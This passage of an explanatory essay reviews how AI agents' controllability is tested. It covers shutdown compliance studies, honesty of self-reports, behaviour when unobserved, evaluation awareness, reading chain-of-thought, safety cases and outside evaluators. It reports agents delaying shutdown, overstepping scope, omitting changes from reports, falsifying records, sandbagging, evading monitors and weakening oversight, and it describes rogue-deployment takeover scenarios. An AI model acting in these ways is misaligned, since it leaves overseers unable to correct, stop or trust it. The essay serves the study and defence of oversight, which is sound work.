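Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and that most of the remaining trouble came from one model. He thinks the experiment gives little support to the claim that future systems will resist shutdown when the result would be catastrophic. That is a fair criticism, but a firm has reason to care about much smaller failures.

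### Stopping in newer models

Tests of newer models cover far more situations. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of agents at work, cut each off partway through, inserted a shutdown request and recorded what a model did next. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the authorised operator. The study tested seven models with six wordings of the request at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests.

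The models failed to comply in 0.8% of software-repair tests, 3.6% of command-line tests, and 1.4% of tests based on real developers' recorded sessions. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 1.1% in every setting.

Confusion about who sent the request doesn't explain all the failures. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. These made up a little under 1% of all tests in those sessions. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a request and then asked to postpone the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted its finished repair. This was mild resistance, but if the engineer had ordered the shutdown because the repair was dangerous, postponing it would have let the model submit the repair she was trying to stop.

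Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check. In some, they gave the models a plain request to stop during command-line tasks. In others, they hid a false request in a file or search result that the model read while working, and the model was supposed to ignore it.

| Model | Failed to obey a direct request | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
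| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly everyone, so a stranger could have disabled it with a line of text. Qwen 3.8 27B ignored every false request to stop, but it also ignored almost half of the direct ones. A good agent stops only for people authorized to stop it, but it can't do this reliably unless the firm gives it a way to identify them. With the signature check, Fable 5's rate fell from 23% to zero.

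An engineer should watch what the agent does after the order as well as what it replies. In 77% of the failures without the signature check, the model went on with the task without refusing or asking for a delay.

These tests don't show whether an agent would work around a real shutdown, because they record a model's first response, and in two of the three settings nobody carried out the commands it proposed. They also wouldn't detect an agent that would obey an order to stop but hides whatever would lead someone to give one. AISI's agent did something similar when it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The tests also don't show how an agent would respond to the shutdown of other agents. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research on "peer preservation", in which AI models act to keep one another running. A firm that uses several agents would need to test for that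 too.

### Asking when uncertain

Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often on complex tasks, but the number of questions doesn't show whether an agent asks the right ones. Anthropic could test this with 20 tasks that lack important information and 20 that are complete. Suppose one agent asks about 18 of the incomplete tasks and two of the complete ones, while another asks about ten of each. Both ask 20 questions, but only the first can tell which tasks are incomplete. An agent that asks about all 40 would catch every gap but soon tire the engineer who has to reply.

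The clearest evidence against an agent is that it guessed about something important after noting in its written reasoning that it was unsure. Sol has a related fault in how it reads instructions, treating anything they don't forbid as allowed.

An agent also needs something safe to do when nobody is available. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend that systems report their uncertainty explicitly, recognise when they have left the conditions they were designed for, and then switch to a safe fallback. If the coding agent finds an unfamiliar tax rule at three in the morning, it should leave the rule alone and write a note for the engineer.

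"The Off-Switch Game" showed that this sign doesn't reveal mistakes an agent makes confidently. The firm's test also covers only the gaps its engineers thought of, and the most dangerous gap may be one that neither they nor the agent noticed.

### Reporting its own actions truthfully

Testing an agent's honesty requires comparing its account with a record it can't alter. An omission can be as serious as a false statement. The coding agent may truthfully report that it corrected the total and that every test passed, without telling the engineer that it changed the tax calculation.

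An agent's honesty is separate from whether it stays in scope. OpenAI's long-running model got around a security check and then told its user, while another agent might stay within its repository but lie about its test results. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* therefore scores overreach and deception separately. Of the 44 cases it lists in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. An engineer who finds that her agent has left its scope therefore has reason to be more cautious about believing its explanation.

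A log can record what an agent did but can't confirm why. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish explanations that people can test from stories that merely justify an outcome afterwards. Suppose an agent's stated reason for changing a tax table is that the rate was wrong. An engineer can run the task again with the correct rate already in the table. If the agent still changes it, the explanation was false or at least incomplete.

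### Acting the same when it believes nobody is watching

A firm can test whether an agent behaves differently when unobserved by running the same tasks twice, changing only whether the agent has reason to believe it is being observed. Suppose the agent acts outside its assigned scope in three of 100 runs when logging appears to be on, and in 20 of 100 when logging appears to be off. It is then responding partly to the chance of being caught, and its record under supervision would badly understate how often it exceeds its scope when unobserved.

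A careful agent should attempt less when nobody is available to answer its questions, so the firm should look only for differences between watched and unwatched runs that make harm more likely. An agent that oversteps equally often in both isn't trustworthy either, but the firm can at least estimate how often it oversteps from the runs it has watched.

Identical behaviour in both versions is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model may recognise both as tests. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, also affects results for every other sign. For example, Google DeepMind's team found that Gemini's reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

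### Detecting, attributing and reversing actions in time

The last sign concerns the people around the agent. They have to notice a harmful action, work out which system caused it, and stop and undo it before the harm becomes permanent. If these steps take times d, a and r, and the harm becomes permanent after time w, people are fast enough only if

d + a + r < w

Suppose a firm's coding agent wrongly changes the tax calculation at 2 p.m. and the firm sends out its invoices at midnight. The firm has ten hours to correct the error. An engineer notices it at 5 p.m., traces it to the agent by 6 p.m. and reverses it by 6:30 p.m., four and a half hours after the change, which is soon enough. If the agent can send invoices itself, there is almost no time for a correction, so the firm has to prevent the action instead.

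People were often too slow to detect rogue AI incidents in 2026. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reviews the cases known by the time of AISI's disclosure. It says each took at least several days to detect, and some took weeks or months.

People can sometimes stop an attack before they know its source. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that Hugging Face did so in July. But OpenAI, the only company able to switch the agents off, did not know it needed to until it recognised them as its own. To take attribution further, METR proposes that companies log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

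Perez, a law professor, argues that stopping a system requires an institution as well as a switch, because someone has to decide which parts of the system people can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. He gives the example of a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026, with his shirt tightening around his throat. People passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. Testing that an off switch works doesn't show whether anybody would use it. A firm could find out by planting a harmless error in an unannounced drill and timing the response.

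Perez also had two language models independently classify some 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. Of the 1,213 he kept, roughly 80% involved no stop. Where somebody could in principle have stopped an agent but didn't, the missing element was mostly technical, whereas for economic and informational harms it was mostly legal or institutional. These results depend on how well the models classified the incident reports, but they are consistent with his survey of the law, which found binding requirements about stopping in only seven of 40 AI governance instruments.

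A stop can also be too broad. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everybody, and full access didn't return until 1 July. A firm will hesitate to stop one agent if it has to shut down its whole website to do so.

Correcting the agent quickly doesn't make it trustworthy. The firm might undo every unauthorised edit within the hour and still face a new one each week. Monitoring single actions also misses slow losses, such as engineers forgetting how the billing code works.

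### When nobody can stop it

In the most extreme case, a system keeps running and nobody can stop it. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, describes this case starting from a "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Cotra's scenario also begins with one. A company could still find these agents and switch them off, so control is lost only if they can stay hidden from an active investigation or keep running despite a determined effort to shut them down.

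METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. It judged that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or make one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

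An agent's motive for evading human control may be to finish a task rather than to gain power. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

None of the 44 incidents METR collected involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them if the companies had applied it. The total doesn't show how often such incidents happen. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 came from the system cards Anthropic publishes about its new models. That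 share may reflect Anthropic's openness as much as its models' behaviour. METR also can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

Later events have tested only part of METR's judgement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came close to meeting its definition of a rogue deployment. OpenAI had launched them but didn't know about the attack, so the incident didn't test whether they could survive a determined effort by the company to shut them down. The October disclosure that agents had weakened OpenAI's internal monitoring is more worrying, because METR's reassurance about the 44 incidents depended on working monitors.

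METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* calls for analysis of whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. A developer that trains its models not to misbehave visibly could see fewer incidents even if the models were no safer.

### Two agents with the same time horizon

Suppose the firm is choosing between two coding agents, Alder and Birch. Each has a 50% time horizon of eight hours, and the firm tests both for the six signs. All the numbers are invented.

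| Test | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 50 repairs that need the billing code, without permission to change it | Changes it in 1 | Changes it in 14 |
| 200 verified orders to stop in the middle of a task | Stops at once in 199 | Finishes its repair first in 30 |
| 20 incomplete tasks and 20 complete ones | Asks about 18 and 2 | Asks about 3 and 2 |
| 100 reports compared with the log | Leaves out a change in 2 | Leaves out a change in 17 |
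| The same 50 repairs with logging apparently off | Changes the billing code in 1 | Changes it in 31 |
| Time for engineers to detect, trace and undo a planted error | 40 minutes | 3 days |

The firm has good reason to trust Alder with the website, but Birch fails every test. The firm can't tell this from their time horizons, which don't measure what an agent does when a limit blocks it.

Careless scoring could even make Birch look better than Alder. If the firm judged the 50 blocked repairs only by whether the checkout page showed the right total, and every billing change corrected that total, Birch would succeed 14 times and Alder once. METR's estimate for Sol similarly rose when cheating counted as success.

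The firm is partly responsible for the figures in the last row. Its engineers take three days with Birch because Birch's reports leave out changes and the firm keeps no independent log of its actions. With one, they might need only a few hours. If the firm moved Alder to a system without a log, its 40 minutes could also become days, even though Alder itself would be the same.

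## How much a record of good behaviour proves

In the firm's tests, Alder changed the billing code without permission in one of 50 repairs, which shows that it doesn't always respect its scope. Even if it had stayed within scope in all 50, the firm couldn't have concluded that Alder always does so, because an agent that oversteps in an average of one repair in 100 has about a 60% chance of completing 50 without a breach.

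No number of clean runs can prove that control will hold, but one clear breach can show that it has failed. The breach has to be clear because monitors raise false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on a model it released in September, reports that its monitor has applied its most severe label, for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, only by mistake or in artificial tests.

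### What clean runs rule out

A clean record is still some evidence of good behaviour, and simple arithmetic shows how much. In a record that wasn't clean, AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be roughly 4% to 15%.

For an agent that has never failed, the data give only an upper limit. If the agent fails with probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

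(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The firm's coding agent makes 300 changes a day, so it would build up a clean record at this pace:

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate they leave open | Time needed at 300 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | Less than a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 days |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | About 270 years |

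Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If the true rate were at that limit, the next 30,000 runs would contain about three failures, or roughly one a month for this agent. If one of the original runs had failed, the limit would be about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, so the firm would need about 47,000 runs to show the same rate.

One failure a month is tolerable if it means a wrong total on a web page, but not if it means permanently losing the customer records. In the earlier example, approving each change was worthwhile if the chance of that loss was more than one in ten million, and it would take 270 years to find out whether it was.

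### Runs that count for less

These limits assume independent runs, but copies of one model share its flaws. If one copy reads a vague instruction as permission, the others probably will too. Suppose the firm's 30,000 runs consist of 300 tasks, each attempted by 100 copies of the agent. If the copies always behave alike on the same task, the firm has only 300 independent observations, and the limit is 1 in 100. If the correlation between copies is only 0.1, the usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, which leaves about 2,750 effective runs and a limit near 1 in 900.

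Agents that communicate make this worse, because one failure can cause others. At AISI, later agents used material that an earlier one had left online, and about 700 agents joined the Hugging Face attack. An average of three failures in 30,000 runs might mean a small mishap every month, or it might mean years without a failure, then hundreds of agents failing together on one afternoon, which would be much harder to contain.

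Some runs are clean only because the agent had no opportunity to fail. Anthropic searched its past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. All four came from tests built by one partner, in which the same configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. A run in which Claude couldn't reach any outside system doesn't show whether it would have left one alone.

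An agent may also hold back for reasons that won't last. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that AISI tested several models in simulated security challenges after its July incident. Most of the models sometimes took unauthorised actions, and Mythos 5 did so most often. Models that didn't complete an attack sometimes wrote that it would be harmful or out of scope, and sometimes that it would be impractical. A table of results would show no completed attack in either case, but an agent that stopped for practical reasons may carry on once it becomes more capable. Claude Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could handle, so it might have taken unauthorised actions more often in longer tests.

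### When a model recognises the test

An agent's good behaviour in a test is evidence about ordinary use only if the agent would act the same way in both. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, said evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

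Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a large part of the difficulty. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Newer models show more of it. When Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra at a high effort setting, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

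Astra behaved well in those tests. In a simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions described the harm false labels would cause, and Astra falsified none. By the arithmetic above, its failure rate under those instructions should be below about 1 in 6,700. But Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, judged that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned, according to Transformer.

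Apollo's caution is justified. Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Then only 15,000 of 30,000 clean runs are informative, and the limit on its failure rate doubles to 1 in 5,000. If the model recognises every test of one kind, such as those that tempt it to act outside its scope, the firm learns nothing about that kind of behaviour, however many tests it runs.

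A model can also notice that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to agents, kept each conversation up to its last step, and had Astra and Sol complete that step with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Awareness that the models wrote down doesn't explain Astra's better result, though awareness they didn't write down could still explain it.

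*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Astra could be faking good behaviour. No behavioural test can rule this out, since a perfect fake would pass. But testers can make faking harder by making tests look like ordinary work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., April 2026) describes simulated work that none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from records of real use.

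Hiding a test is difficult. When AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, it worked out AISI's name and the identity of an AISI staff member, despite countermeasures. AISI also advises caution about its results. In a test of whether models would continue sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7's zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because models increasingly recognise tests and these tests cover few kinds of misbehaviour.

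### Reading the model's reasoning

If behaviour in tests is hard to interpret, developers can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, called its chain of thought. Investigators used this reasoning to learn why agents attacked Hugging Face. It can also show whether an agent made a mistake or did something wrong on purpose, which its actions alone often can't.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor in this way than Sol was. Astra writes less before it acts and is less likely to include anything incriminating. It can also do more tasks without any written reasoning, and it has much more control over what it writes. OpenAI tested this control by telling models how to write their reasoning, such as by avoiding certain words. In reasoning of similar length, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%.

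When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. In some cases, it tried to evade monitoring simply because it knew about the monitor.

OpenAI gives several reasons not to overstate this. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. Monitors that also had access to the model's actions did much better, and in the sabotage test, a sensitive monitor with access to everything missed almost nothing. OpenAI also says it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well.

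A clean record is also harder to trust when a model's written reasoning reveals less. OpenAI's monitor relied on written reasoning to flag the 73 severe cases for Sol and 34 for Astra. If it caught 80% of Sol's severe actions but only 40% of Astra's, to use invented rates, the true totals would be about 91 and 85, and nearly all of Astra's apparent improvement would disappear. The real catch rates may be much closer together, but the comparison between the two models depends on them.

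If a monitor catches a fraction d of failures and flags none in n runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/(nd). OpenAI's monitor found none of the most severe cases in its 54,218 tasks. That would put their rate below about 1 in 18,000 if the monitor catches every case, but only below about 1 in 9,000 if it catches half. This upper limit rises further if agents falsify their records, as some did in the Hugging Face attack.

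### AISI's test of Astra

OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In late September, AISI published a result that suggests otherwise, from a test for supply-chain attacks, which put harmful code into software that other people rely on. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes how AISI gave agents security challenges with a named target, in a simulated world that also contained outsiders, such as people who maintain public software. AISI measured how often the agents attacked those outsiders without being asked.

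According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity.

Other tests of the same two models gave very different results. Apollo ran the test with data labels, AISI ran the one with outside software, and OpenAI ran the rest.

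| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted system outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Falsified data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| Received a severe flag on a simulated coding task | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completed an attack through outside software | 6.3% | 29.2% |

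The tests in the first and last rows are both meant to show whether an agent with a very hard task will attack something it shouldn't, yet they rank the two models in opposite orders. Someone who had seen only the first five rows would have thought Astra the safer model in every respect. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and AISI's result is a good example of this.

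The 29.2% figure doesn't show how often Astra attacks strangers in its work, because AISI designed the scenarios to provoke such attacks. One of its two main sets consisted of the ten scenarios that had most often provoked them with GPT-6, which would exaggerate Astra's rate and bias any comparison with Sol against Astra. An earlier count in OpenAI's system card is lower, at 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI made it clearer that the internet was off limits, the count fell to 2 of 500. This change of wording cut the rate thirtyfold, but 0.4% is still 40 times the 1-in-10,000 rate discussed above.

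Asking when uncertain is one of the signs of control, and Astra did better on it than Sol and GPT-5.5, which never asked. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. But it sometimes treated this as approval and went ahead, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

A simulation without safeguards can show that a model is capable of an unauthorised action and inclined to take it in some circumstances. It can also show what might happen if the safeguards failed. To estimate how often attacks would happen in use, one needs three numbers:

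attacks per session = (share of sessions that offer the opportunity) × (chance that the model attacks) × (chance that the safeguards miss it)

AISI's test bears only on how often a model attacks when it has the opportunity. If the opportunity arose in one session in 1,000 and safeguards missed one attack in 100, a 29.2% attack rate would mean about 29 successful attacks in ten million sessions. If it arose in only one session in a million, there would probably be none. The attack rate and the rate at which safeguards fail may also be linked, since a model that is better at attacking may be better at getting past safeguards.

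AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have known the world was simulated. Astra often raised this possibility in its reasoning and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it rightly believes that nobody real is affected, the result is much less worrying. But a model can be wrong about this. In earlier incidents, models from other developers called their surroundings simulated and then attacked real targets. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions wrongly stated that it was in a simulation.

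### Staged access

If tests can't settle the question, a developer can extend the record through real use while limiting the harm a failure could do. The developer might start with a few users and narrow permissions, then add users and permissions as the clean record gets longer.

After n runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. If the next stage also has n runs, the developer should be ready for up to about three failures, and if it has ten times as many, for about 30. The developer should therefore expand only as fast as its engineers could undo that many failures.

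OpenAI did something like this with Astra. The model had to pass alignment tests before anyone inside the company could use it. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI says its safeguards have to cover the model's own unauthorised actions as well as misuse by customers.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation should matter more than tests before release. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. Staged deployment can still miss problems that appear only at a larger scale, because a trial with ten agents can't show what 1,200 will do once they find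 a way to talk to one another.

### Safety cases

A developer can also make a safety case, which AISI treats as an organised argument that a system is safe in one specific setting. The developer breaks that claim into parts and gives evidence for each, rather than pointing to a long clean record.

Suppose the firm wants to show that its coding agent will permanently destroy the customer records less than once in 100 years. The agent makes about 110,000 changes a year, and 30,000 clean runs suggest that it will try to delete records in fewer than 1 in 10,000 changes, or at most 11 times a year. The firm tests its access limits with 300 planted deletion attempts. The limits stop them all, so by the same arithmetic they should miss fewer than 1 in 100. The firm tests its backups in the same way and gets the same result. Together, these figures imply a permanent loss less than once in about 900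 years. The clean runs alone could not support that conclusion, but adding a few hundred tests was enough.

But the multiplication assumes that the protections fail independently. If a single stolen password would defeat both, and half the attempts that got past the access limits also reached the backups, the firm could lose its records about once in 18 years. A safety case makes such an assumption visible so that people can challenge it, but doesn't make it true.

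A safety case can also go out of date quickly. In 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, but a later model may have them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. AISI had again switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. AISI also found that a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than it intended. A firm's safety case should allow for similar mistakes, since even a specialist government institute made one.

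### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders need to check these arguments, and they can do so properly only if they have access to the failures, the number of runs and the tests that the developer didn't publish. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI soon promised to do the same.

Anthropic has since gone further. In October, it gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

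METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level need permission to publish. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes the access but says that six people can't audit a company of this kind and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Six people can still investigate a particular incident or check a particular safety case, but they can't vouch for material they didn't have time to read.

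Other arrangements are less independent. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. Accenture also doesn't meet the standard described in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, which reports that evaluators are supposed to be independent of the developer, for example by taking no funding from it.

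OpenAI's pledge came into question in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear could leave evaluators knowing less, because they learn a lot from what employees tell them.

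The main objection to all these arrangements is that they are voluntary, so developers still decide who gets access, what those people see and, in many cases, what they may publish. The evidence still has value, but a clean public record proves less under these conditions, as it does when a monitor is poor. If California's allegations are right, OpenAI disclosed only about a third of the cases in which it lost control of its agents. If a developer disclosed failures at that rate, 30,000 runs without a public incident would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 3,300, instead of 1 in 10,000. If evaluators could read the original logs and publish what they found, that limit would come back down.
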